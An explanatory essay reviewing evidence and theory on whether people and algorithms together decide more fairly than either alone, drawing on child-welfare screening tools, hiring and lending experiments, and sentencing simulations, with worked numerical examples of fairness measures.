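# Do people and algorithms decide more fairly together? The evidence, and the case for oversight from dignity, legitimacy and accountability

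## What combining people and algorithms means, and what oversight is for

Courts, welfare agencies, employers and lenders use algorithms to help decide whom to release before trial, which family to visit, whom to interview and whose loan to approve. In many of these settings, the algorithm supplies a score or a recommendation, and a person makes the decision or can change it. This is usually called augmentation, in contrast to automation, where the algorithm's output takes effect by itself. Many people expect augmentation to be fairer than a decision made by a person or an algorithm alone, and governments often require it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms.

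Child protection gives a concrete case. In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to go through new reports of suspected abuse or neglect, and decide for each report whether to send an investigator. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe a tool that the county put on trial there from November 2020 to March 2022. After the team had heard the full report, one member, typically the supervisor, looked up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score stands for the predicted chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years: under 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at 15, and 48 per cent at 20. (A child with a 15 is therefore much closer in predicted risk to a child with a 1 than to a child with a 20. The percentages were on the screen, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score.)

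The model behind the score uses several hundred facts, mostly about the household's past contact with child protection. It does not use the new allegation, which the team has just heard. A child with no history will tend to score low even if the caller describes sexual abuse, in which case state law requires an investigation whatever the score. A child with a long history may score high even when the new complaint would not legally count as abuse or neglect.

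### Where the person comes in

The Colorado tool gives advice, in the form of a score, before a team makes a decision. The team doesn't have to look at the score or follow it. According to their notes, teams consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could.

When people instead approve each output, the algorithm's proposed result stands unless someone declines it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a similar 1–20 score since August 2016, and its system marks some reports "auto screen-in", which makes an investigation the default but lets staff refuse. According to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff accepted the default in 61 per cent of such cases over the first two years. The formal arrangement is a poor guide to who is really deciding, because these staff refused the default about four times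 in ten, while a team with complete freedom could follow the score every time.

A third possibility is monitoring with power to intervene, where the system runs by itself and a person steps in when something looks wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that overseers can watch single outputs as they appear or watch totals over days and weeks. Watching totals matters for fairness because a gap between groups shows up there but rarely in a single case. Monitoring is also difficult. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave twelve people 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, or about fifteen seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

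Finally, in review on appeal, the algorithm's output takes effect and a person reviews it only if someone objects. This depends on the affected person knowing there is something to object to. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to flag people for fraud. It sent them questionnaires through online mailboxes that many never checked, and if they didn't answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

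Writers on the subject often sort these arrangements into a human "in the loop" (taking part in the decision), "on the loop" (supervising it) and "off the loop" (absent). Crootof and colleagues count supervisors as in the loop, along with people who merely rubber-stamp the output, because the law so often puts people in that position. Human oversight is used more narrowly here, to mean that people with the power to change the result monitor, review or correct an algorithm's output. That power alone may not be enough. Faas and colleagues adopt a list of four conditions for an effective overseer, who needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own conduct (not being exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. Institutional oversight is the review of whether an organisation may use an algorithm at all, and how.

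### Following advice and ignoring it

An override is a decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation. Whether overrides help depends a good deal on private information, meaning facts about a case that are available to the person but not to the algorithm. In Colorado, private information includes the new allegation and a social worker's sense that the caller is a parent in a custody fight.

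People also misuse algorithms' advice in known ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, as when a team sees a score of 19 and barely discusses the allegation. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a machine's advice even when following it would lead to better decisions. Selective adherence means following the advice when it fits what one already believes about a person or group, and ignoring it otherwise. A worker who accepts high scores for poor families and explains them away for rich ones can turn an unbiased score into biased decisions.

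Caseworkers in real meetings have shown something close to selective adherence. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of discussions of 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, where some of the teams had a score to consult. In the transcripts, caseworkers never questioned a score that matched their own view. When the score did not match, they usually found reasons to think it was wrong, and a high score changed the decision in only two cases. But these workers were defending a view of the case, which need not be a prejudice about a group, and they often had information that the model lacked. To tell whether an override rests on private information or on aversion to algorithms or prejudice, an observer needs data on what happened afterwards as well as the score and the decision.

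### Four ways to measure fairness

A disparity is a difference between groups in how often they receive a given decision or suffer a given error. An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. Two offices, North and South, have identical caseloads of 1,000 reports about families in group A and 1,000 about families in group B. At each office, a child is in real danger in 300 of the A families and 200 of the B families.

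| | North, group A | North, group B | South, group A | South, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endangered families investigated | 240 of 300 | 160 of 200 | 210 of 300 | 160 of 200 |
| Safe families investigated | 70 of 700 | 80 of 800 | 70 of 700 | 120 of 800 |
| All families investigated | 31% | 24% | 28% | 28% |
| Endangered families missed | 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Safe families wrongly investigated | 10% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

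*Equal selection rates.* South passes because it investigates 28 per cent of each group. North investigates 31 per cent of one group and 24 per cent of the other, so it fails. Computer scientists call this measure statistical parity, and *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) links it to an assumption that the groups are fundamentally the same in whatever the decision is about, which is not true in the example.

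The *selection-rate ratio* is the lower selection rate divided by the higher. If an employer hires 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 35 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.70. Under the 80 per cent rule of thumb, from the US government's 1978 guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of possible discrimination, though not proof. North's ratio is 24/31, or 0.77, so it fails. But if we count the families that North leaves alone, the ratio is 69/76, or 0.91, which passes. Both calculations use the same families and decisions, so anyone quoting such a ratio should state which outcome it counts.

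The rule's official status in the United States is uncertain. NT Lakis reports that the federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its regulations on 31 July 2026, after a Justice Department opinion found their approach inconsistent with civil rights law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its own version, with final action projected for November. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that this would leave in place the statute requiring employers to justify selection procedures that have a disparate impact. The ratio is also used outside hiring. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) applies it to a child-welfare algorithm.

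*Equal error rates* means making each of two errors, missing a family in danger and investigating a safe one, at the same rate in both groups. North does this. South misses endangered children more often in group A and investigates safe families more often in group B. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016) calls such gaps "disparate mistreatment" and gives the example of police stops in New York, where Black people were more likely than white people to be stopped without having an illegal weapon.

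*Unwarranted disparity* is the disparity that remains between people who are alike in the outcome the decision is supposed to track. It can be expressed as one figure by averaging the gap between groups among endangered families and the gap among safe ones, weighted by each kind of family's share of the whole caseload (here 25 and 75 per cent). South has equal selection rates, but its unwarranted disparity is substantial, at 0.25 × (80 − 70) + 0.75 × (15 − 10) = 6.25 percentage points more investigation of group B than of comparable families in group A. For North the figure is zero, although its selection rates differ. Because gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the average, an unwarranted disparity of zero does not guarantee equal error rates.

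Calling a difference between groups "unwarranted" can mislead, because data cannot settle whether it is. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that when the underlying rate of the outcome differs between groups, using one threshold for everybody will generally produce different error rates, even if the risk estimates are perfectly accurate. Suppose group A has 500 families with a 10 per cent risk and 500 with a 40 per cent risk, while group B has 800 at 10 per cent and 200 at 40 per cent. If an office investigates every family at 40 per cent, it will investigate 300 of the 750 safe families in group A (40 per cent) and 120 of the 840 in group B (14 per cent). Someone who thinks fairness means treating families with the same predicted risk alike will see nothing wrong here, while someone who thinks safe families should face the same chance of a visit, whatever their group,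 will see a large injustice.

An office that investigates nobody has equal selection rates, equal error rates and no unwarranted disparity, so a fairness figure means little without the overall number of errors. Measuring error rates or unwarranted disparity also requires knowing who was really in danger. Often researchers can see the outcome only for people who received one of the decisions, such as defendants whom a judge released. They call this the selective labels problem. Grimon and Mills avoided it by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families.

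### What the person is there to do

Fairer results are only one reason to involve a person. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that person can play, and complain that policymakers rarely say which they have in mind.

The most obvious role is corrective. The person catches factual errors, adjusts a general recommendation to unusual circumstances, or counteracts bias in the output. In Michigan, a later audit found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings MIDAS had made without human review were wrong, against 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. That is a big difference, but the two sets of cases may not have been alike, and review that leaves 44 per cent of findings wrong is a weak safeguard. In a resilience role, the person takes over when the system breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot fails. In a friction role, the person slows the process down, which is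 useful where speed itself can do harm, as in high-frequency trading. All three roles are justified only if the person improves outcomes or at least prevents some bad ones.

Other roles have little to do with the quality of decisions. An interface role helps people use the system. A "warm body" role protects someone's job. A stand-in role shows that somebody has acted on the risks of automation, whether or not the action works. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently fill this role.

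That leaves the dignitary, justificatory and accountability roles, which are the serious candidates for a case that does not rest on better outcomes:

- Dignity is a person's standing as someone owed respect, and not merely as a case to be processed; the argument is that a grave decision about someone calls for another human being's consideration.
- Legitimacy is an authority's right to decide (normative legitimacy) or the belief of the people affected that it has that right (perceived legitimacy), and a person who can give reasons may support either.
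- Accountability is a relation in which a decision-maker must explain and justify conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences, and an algorithm cannot stand in that relation.

Whether dignity, legitimacy and accountability count as benefits of oversight can depend on how one defines its success. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a hearing before an official who listens, explains and then confirms the algorithm's result achieves nothing, unless one counts the lack of a hearing as a harm in itself.

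### Fairer than what?

The claim that people and algorithms decide more fairly together could mean more fairly than people alone, than the algorithm alone, or than either. Suppose social workers alone produce an unwarranted disparity of 8 percentage points, the algorithm alone produces 3, and the two together produce 5. An agency that gave its social workers the tool would reduce the disparity from 8 points to 5. But compared with letting the algorithm decide alone, a law that required a human decision before the agency acted on the score would raise the disparity from 3 points to 5. When a person and an algorithm together do better than either does alone, this is called complementarity. Here it would require a disparity below 3 points, which is a much more demanding standard than doing better than the social workers.

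The evidence for these comparisons is also uneven. Researchers can compare the combination with the person alone by randomly choosing the cases in which staff get the tool, as the Colorado trial did. To compare it with the algorithm alone, a child welfare trial would have to let the algorithm decide by itself whether a child is safe. Grimon and Mills considered such a trial arm legally and practically infeasible, so they had to estimate from their data how the algorithm would have done without people.

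## The argument that people and algorithms decide more fairly together

Officials who decide about individuals are expected both to apply the same rules to everyone and to respond to the circumstances of each case, and these demands conflict. Algorithms may provide the consistency, and people can consider the circumstances. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, says many oversight rules are written in the hope of obtaining "the best of both worlds". Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight achieves what they want from it.

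### Five premises

The hope bundles together several claims, and each of them could be false while the others are true.

1. *The person and the algorithm make different errors.* If both misjudge the same families, neither can correct the other. This is a real worry where an algorithm learns from past human decisions, as the Colorado score learns from past removals. The premise fails if the two go wrong in the same cases, or if one of them does at least as well as the other in every kind of case.
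2. *The person can tell when the algorithm is wrong or unfair.* The premise fails if reviewers override bad advice no more often than good advice.
3. *The person's overrides do not bring in bias of their own.* The premise fails if overrides favour one group among people who received the same advice and are alike in the outcome that matters.
4. *The algorithm restrains bias that the person would otherwise show.* A loan officer may find it harder to refuse someone on a hunch with a low predicted risk of default on the screen. The premise fails if staff who see the advice show as much disparity as staff who don't, or more.
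5. *These conditions hold in ordinary working life.* The premise fails if benefits found in a laboratory, or in the first months of a trial, disappear under full caseloads, deadlines and fear of blame.

If premises 4 and 5 hold, the combination is fairer than people alone. Staff who blindly followed a fairer algorithm would decide more fairly than before, even if they could not spot any of its mistakes. For people to improve on the algorithm alone by correcting it, premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 must hold. How biased people would have been without the algorithm doesn't affect whether they improve on it. Complementarity requires all five premises.

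A trial in which a tool made social workers' decisions fairer is not evidence that social workers make the tool's decisions fairer. Experiments in hiring and lending bear mainly on premise 2, studies of judges on premise 3, child protection trials on premise 4, and comparisons across many settings on premise 5.

Premises 2 and 3 resemble two principles that Green and colleagues proposed for decisions made with an algorithm's help, as described in the survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022). The principles are that people should accurately judge their own performance and the algorithm's, and that they should use the algorithm without bias regarding race, gender and similar traits. The argument for augmentation holds only if people actually meet these standards.

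### Knowing when to disagree

The different errors of people and algorithms help only if they stay different once the person has seen the algorithm's advice. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, model an algorithm that ranks a set of options and passes the top few to a person, who picks one, as when a doctor chooses from a shortlist of diagnoses. If the two are equally accurate and rank the options independently, a shortlist of two gives them a better chance of finding the right option than either has alone. But if the algorithm's order sways the person's own ranking, the pair does worse than either alone. This is a problem for any office that shows staff a score before they have formed a view.

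Even when the person's view is independent of the algorithm's, the person has to know which cases to override, and confidence is a poor guide. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider partners who are calibrated, meaning that when one of them puts a risk at 80 per cent, the outcome happens 80 per cent of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for turning the partners' predictions into a yes or no will sometimes be less accurate than the worse partner, unless it practically always defers to the same one. This applies both to averaging the predictions and to following whoever is more confident.

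Suppose a social worker puts the risk at 80 per cent for each of 100 reports, and 80 of the children are in danger. The algorithm gives low scores only to the 20 reports about children who are safe. If the social worker overrides a low score whenever they judge the risk to be 80 per cent or more, all 20 overrides will be wrong. The estimate of 80 per cent is correct for the 100 reports taken together, but none of the children in the low-scoring reports is in danger.

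The exception is a calibrated person who overrides the algorithm only when certain. This does no harm, because if every report of some kind involves real danger, no score can pick out a safe one among them. In other cases, the theorem rules out a guarantee without records of which was right when the person and the algorithm disagreed, though a particular combination may still work well. The theorem covers only accuracy. To check that people can recognise *unfair* advice, an agency would need the same records for each group separately.

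### Why fair advice does not guarantee fair decisions

Suppose a bank has an algorithm that recommends the same share of each group for a loan. The Computing Community Consortium's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report by computer scientists and economists, points out that the decisions need not share this property unless the decision-maker strictly follows the advice. The arithmetic is simple. Let *a* be the share of a group that the algorithm recommends favourably, *f* the share of those recommendations that staff follow, and *o* the share of unfavourable recommendations that they overturn. The final favourable rate is then

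*a·f + (1 − a)·o*

The figures for these two banks are invented:

| | *a* | *f* | *o* | Final favourable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal advice, group A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |
| Equal advice, group B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 |
| Unequal advice, group A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 |
| Unequal advice, group B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.36 + 0.15 = 0.51 |

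At the bank with equal advice, the gap of 10 percentage points comes entirely from staff overturning refusals more often for one group than the other. An auditor would miss it by checking only the algorithm's advice or how often staff accept its approvals. The gap widens when the algorithm turns down more people, because staff then have more refusals to overturn. If it recommended only a tenth of each group, the same staff behaviour would produce final approval rates of 0.36 and 0.18, a gap of 18 percentage points.

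At the bank with unequal advice, staff shrink the gap from 10 points to 1. They may have recognised that the advice was unfair and found creditworthy applicants in group B whom the algorithm underrated. They may also have approved extra applicants from group B to even up the numbers, including some who will default. These explanations would be easier to tell apart if the formula were applied separately to applicants who would repay and to those who would not.

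The gap can also shrink simply because staff sometimes overturn the algorithm's advice. If they follow and overturn advice at the same rates for both groups, the final gap is (*f* − *o*) times the algorithm's gap. With *f* at 0.9 and *o* at 0.1, a gap of 10 points becomes 8, even if staff choose their overrides at random. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence for premise 2 unless the decisions are also at least as accurate as before.

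*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves more generally that combining fair algorithms can produce an unfair system, and that combining unfair ones can produce a fair system. In one of its examples, an employer and a seller of household goods compete for a single advertising slot. Suppose the employer bids half the time for each of two equally qualified people. The seller bids independently, 80 per cent of the time for one person and 20 per cent for the other, and always outbids the employer. The first person will see the job advert 10 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, although the employer treated them identically. A human reviewer is also part of the system, so testing the reviewer and the algorithm separately cannot establish whether they decide fairly together.

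### Why people might treat the same advice differently

Staff who override advice more often for one group may be prejudiced, but an unprejudiced person can have reason to do the same. Suppose an algorithm flags 80 per cent of endangered families and 20 per cent of safe ones, in both groups. Of 1,000 families in each group, 400 are endangered in group A and 100 in group B. The algorithm flags 440 families in group A, of which 320 (73 per cent) are endangered, and 260 in group B, of which 80 (31 per cent) are endangered. A social worker who wants to investigate whenever danger is more likely than not should act on the flag in group A and ignore it in group B.

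Morgan and Pass (2017), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, prove that this conflict is nearly unavoidable. Either the algorithm's output has different error rates for the groups, or a rational user sometimes gains by treating the same output differently depending on the group. The exceptions are when the groups have nearly equal underlying rates or the data separate the two outcomes perfectly. The proof assumes that the user knows each person's group and cares only about getting decisions right, so Premise 3 can fail without ill will. Real officials may refuse to use group membership, or the law may forbid it, but they then give up some accuracy.

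Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, study a person who does start out biased, in that they believe the difference between two groups is larger than it is. They ask whether it helps to withhold the protected trait, such as gender or race, from the algorithm. Withholding it removes any difference in treatment between people who are otherwise alike if the algorithm makes the decisions, but can increase that difference if a person makes them with the algorithm's help.

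Suppose an employer believes that applicants from group A score 10 points higher on a skills test than otherwise similar applicants from group B, but the real difference is 2 points. An algorithm gives the employer the average score of similar past applicants. If it pools the groups, the employer learns nothing about the difference and still believes the gap is 10 points. If it averages each group separately, the employer can combine the data with the prior belief. An employer who gives the data three times as much weight as the belief will estimate a gap of (10 + 3 × 2)/4, or 4 points.

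| Difference in estimates for otherwise similar people | Trait withheld | Trait included |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides | 0 | 2 |
| Biased person decides with its advice | 10 | 4 |

Gillis and colleagues prove this reversal for large samples of past cases, under the fairly strong assumptions that the data are unbiased and that the person wants to be accurate and is willing to learn from the data. Someone who dislikes group B, or whose belief evidence cannot change, may not improve at all. If the employer had instead started out believing that the groups did not differ, the separate averages would have *created* a gap of 1.5 points. Including the trait therefore helps when staff exaggerate a difference, and an agency would need to know that its staff do.

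Their experiment supports the idea less clearly than it first seems to. They asked 1,241 people to guess test-takers' maths scores from age, gender and education, and showed them other test-takers' average scores to help. Some participants saw averages that pooled men and women, while others saw a separate average for each. Women had scored higher than men, but participants who saw pooled averages guessed that women had scored lower. Among those who saw separate averages, the difference between guesses for men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

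But these figures reflect the mix of ages and education levels among the test-takers. When the researchers balanced the profiles, participants with pooled averages rated men and women about equally, while those with separate averages rated women higher. Disparity rose on the model's own measure, which compares otherwise similar people, while the guesses became more accurate. The researchers call these results preliminary.

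*Learning Representational Disparities* (2025) pursues premise 4 more directly, by proposing an aid that learns which differences the decision-maker should correct to reduce unequal outcomes and shows them to that person. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions, correcting all of these differences would remove the disparity in outcomes. The proof assumes that the decision-maker would make the corrections, which a busy official might not do.

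### Advice that stays safe however people respond

In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) look for recommendations that cannot make a person's decisions less fair, whichever ones the person adopts, so that the algorithm's designer does not have to predict how people will use it. Their main measure of fairness requires only one of the two error rates to be equal across groups. In sentencing, Black and white defendants who would not reoffend must have the same chance of a reduced sentence.

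Suppose a judge working alone reduces the sentence for 60 per cent of such white defendants and 40 per cent of such Black defendants, a gap of 20 points. An algorithm that recommends a rate of 70 per cent for both groups is fair by itself. But if the judge adopts its rate only for white defendants, the final rates are 70 and 40 per cent, and the gap grows to 30 points. A recommended rate of 60 per cent for both groups cannot widen the gap, because the white rate stays at 60 however often the judge follows it, and the Black rate ends up between 40 and 60.

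The general condition has three parts. For every kind of case, the algorithm's recommended rate must be no higher than the judge's own rate for the group the judge favours, and no lower than the judge's for the other group. The algorithm's overall gap must also be no larger than the judge's. Rates of 55 and 45 per cent would qualify, even though an algorithm deciding alone at those rates would be unfair.

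This protection can stop the algorithm from correcting the judge's mistakes. In the example, the algorithm cannot recommend 70 per cent for white defendants, even if the judge is sending people to prison who would never have reoffended. If the judge is already perfectly fair, the only safe advice is a copy of the judge's own decisions, which is useless. Ge and colleagues also prove that in some settings no advice can be safe, fair by itself and at least as accurate as the judge. They suggest that a designer may then do better to give up on making the algorithm fair by itself.

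The guarantee also depends on the form the advice takes. In the model, the judge sees a rate or score for a kind of case, and adopts it, ignores it or averages it with a personal estimate. Suppose the algorithm instead gives separate yes-or-no recommendations within one kind of case, and recommends leniency at the safe rate of 60 per cent for both groups. A judge could accept every lenient recommendation for white defendants and decide the other 40 per cent personally. If the judge's views are unrelated to the algorithm's recommendations, 84 per cent of white defendants would get reduced sentences (60 + 0.6 × 40). If the judge accepted only the harsh recommendations for Black defendants and decided the rest personally, 24 per cent of them would get reduced sentences. The gap would be 60 points, even though the advice was "safe" in the model's sense.

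Ge and colleagues simulated their approach with sentencing records from Virginia, where judges began to receive a risk assessment in 2002. An algorithm designed to be fair by itself improved fairness on average across 170 judges, but made 14 per cent of them less fair. The most accurate algorithm made 54 per cent of them less fair. With the safe recommendations, two judges became very slightly less fair, probably because of estimation error. The percentages are rough because the simulation assumes that judges would have responded to each new algorithm as they did to the real one, but it does show that fairness can improve on average while some judges become less fair.

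### When the combination beats both partners, and who loses

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out when complementarity in accuracy is possible. They divide cases into kinds and suppose that the combined error for each kind lies somewhere between the person's and the algorithm's. Their example is a doctor who grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. Call the two kinds of case, each half of the total, older and younger patients. The figures are average errors in grades:

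| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Younger patients | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| All patients | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

This works because the doctor relies mostly on the algorithm for older patients, giving personal judgement 25 per cent of the weight, and mostly on personal judgement for younger ones, giving it 75 per cent. The gain over the algorithm alone is the weight on the doctor times the doctor's advantage (the algorithm's error minus the doctor's), averaged over all patients. For older patients that is 0.25 × (0.20 − 1.15), or about −0.24, and for younger patients 0.75 × (0.80 − 0.35), or about 0.34. The average gain is 0.05, so the average error falls from 0.50 to 0.45. A doctor who always gave both sources equal weight would have an average error of 0.625. More generally, complementarity is impossible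 if the weight never varies, or if one partner is at least as good for every kind of case. These are premises 2 and 1 in mathematical form.

But younger patients were better off with the doctor alone, and this kind of result is not specific to these numbers. If every kind of patient gained from adding the algorithm, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor for every kind, and adding the doctor could then only make its decisions worse. So when the pair beats both partners, at least one kind of patient gains nothing compared with the doctor alone. The claim in the paper's introduction that at least one group does worse is slightly too strong, because a doctor who completely ignored the algorithm for younger patients would leave them exactly as well off as before, though this would take very good knowledge of where the algorithm is weak.

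The result also depends on the assumption that the pair can never do better than both the person alone and the algorithm alone on the same kind of case. If a score prompted the doctor to order a useful test, the pair might do better than both, and then everyone could gain.

Whether any of this is unfair depends on who falls into each kind of case. If the kinds line up with race or sex, a more accurate system can leave one group with worse decisions than it had before. The gap in error between groups can shrink or grow. In the example above, the gap between older and younger patients falls from 0.80 for the doctor and 0.60 for the algorithm to 0.02 for the two together. In another of the paper's examples, the pair beats both partners on average, yet the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups rises slightly, from 0.80 for the person and 0.83 for the algorithm to about 0.84. The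 combined gap cannot exceed both partners' gaps if the person is the better partner for one of those two groups and the algorithm is the better partner for the other, but it can still be wider than the gap when the person decides alone.

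## Whether reviewers correct unfair advice: hiring and lending

If people can tell when an algorithm is unfair, they should reject unfair advice more often than fair advice. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one.

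### Recruiters and bankers with a fair or an unfair AI

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 528 members of the public to play the part of applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to send back to the lender. A few months later, professional recruiters and bankers each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The researchers paid recruiters according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, and bankers according to how much one of theirs had sent back.

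The 1,411 professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Of these professionals, 460 chose without help. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. The other 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans more weakly. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them on screen how gender and nationality had affected each applicant's grade.

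Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles, although 51 per cent had said beforehand that they preferred men. With the fair AI this difference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps above the other's, the professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever one they had, but those with an AI earned no more than those without.

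Such weak influence could reverse the result for women if the original preference for them was small. As an invented example, suppose that people choosing alone pick the woman in 52 of 100 mixed pairs, and that a recommendation makes them 5 percentage points more likely to pick the person it favours. If the AI favours the man in 80 of those pairs and the woman in 20, the woman's share changes by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5, or −3 points, so she is picked in 49 pairs. Reviewers can ignore most of a biased algorithm's recommendations and still pass on some of its bias, because the recommendations mostly favour one group, while the reviewers' own reasons for disagreeing don't consistently favour either.

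The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, by about the same amount in all three conditions. The fair AI did not weaken this effect much, but it did not strengthen it much either. That is reassuring, because some researchers had worried that a fair AI would give prejudiced people a neutral baseline from which to discriminate more precisely.

According to the paper's conclusion, people overrode the fair AI to favour the candidates they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its advice matched their preferences. This pattern can arise without selective adherence, because someone who leans towards men by the same amount with or without advice will agree more often with advice that favours men. To show that people treat advice differently when it matches their preferences, researchers have to compare their choices with those they would have made without it,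 and here that comparison showed no difference.

A more charitable explanation for why nobody corrected the generic AI is that correcting it could cost them money. The generic AI predicted applicants' performance more accurately than the fair AI (91 per cent against 85 per cent in hiring), although the researchers did not test either AI on a separate set of applicants. Their measure of discrimination compares people with similar profiles, not people who solved the same number of sums. A recruiter who noticed that the AI favoured men, and thought that men would solve more sums, had a financial reason to follow its advice.

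Real employers have such reasons too, so the experiment is still relevant. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the algorithm, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had been right. Without that feedback, even reviewers who want to learn when the algorithm is wrong will find it hard.

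*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the official report on the experiment, presents the study to policymakers as overturning the assumption that human oversight will automatically counteract an AI's bias. The results are evidence that oversight does not do so automatically. They are less informative about lending in particular, because the paper describes the results for recruiters and bankers together, and returning play money in a five-minute game is very different from repaying a mortgage.

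### Choosing between equally good candidates

People followed biased advice much more closely in an American experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people from an online panel four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the résumés were about equally good, two from White men and two from men of one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The researchers signalled each man's group through his name and membership of student and cultural associations. The fifth was for a different occupation, to catch people who weren't paying attention.

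Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with recommendations that the researchers had made up. One set was neutral, recommending one White candidate and one other. Another had a moderate racial bias, with rates of bias taken from a test of real language models on résumés. The severely biased set recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose three of the four qualified ones, and so had to favour one group. The researchers measured how often people favoured the White group. The selection rates in the last two columns are calculated from that figure.

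| Advice, for high-status jobs | White candidates favoured | White candidates selected | Other candidates selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 75% | 75% |
| Neutral | 49% | 74% | 76% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 88% | 63% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 90% | 95% | 55% |
| Moderately favours other candidates | 25% | 63% | 88% |
| Severely favours other candidates | 9% | 55% | 95% |

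The 90 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten chosen candidates were White, but the effect is still very large. The selection-rate ratio falls from about 1 to 0.71 under moderate bias and 0.58 under severe bias, both well below the 80 per cent rule of thumb. Participants favoured White candidates about as often as the AI did when its bias was moderate, and resisted only slightly when it was severe.

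Wilson and colleagues conclude that having a human in the loop, as employers currently do, cannot effectively prevent AI bias. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* likewise concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short.

In this experiment, though, reviewers had little to correct in any single choice. The four good candidates were about equally qualified, so accepting a recommendation never produced a worse interview list, and it settled a hard choice quickly. The unfairness was in the pattern of recommendations, and each participant saw only three sets of them. The result is a strong warning about close calls between similar candidates, which are common in hiring, but it doesn't show whether people would pass over a clearly better candidate because an AI recommended someone else.

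A low opinion of the AI did little to protect participants from its bias. When the AI was severely biased towards non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 points less likely to favour White candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant resisted one kind of bias. When severely biased advice matched a common stereotype (White candidates for high-status jobs, others for low-status ones), their choices moved by only 4 points on average, but when it went against the stereotype, they moved by 49. Perhaps people recognise the kind of discrimination they have heard about, but this was an exploratory analysis of a subgroup, so that is a hypothesis at best.

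The study did not specifically recruit hiring professionals, although prior hiring experience made no detectable difference. The researchers began with 2,300 choices, dropped 345 because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, and dropped another 429 because of an error in how often the AI recommended each group. The effects are so large that these exclusions probably don't undermine the main result.

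### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested selective adherence more directly, in experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judging teachers received a prediction of each teacher's performance, which other evidence contradicted. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

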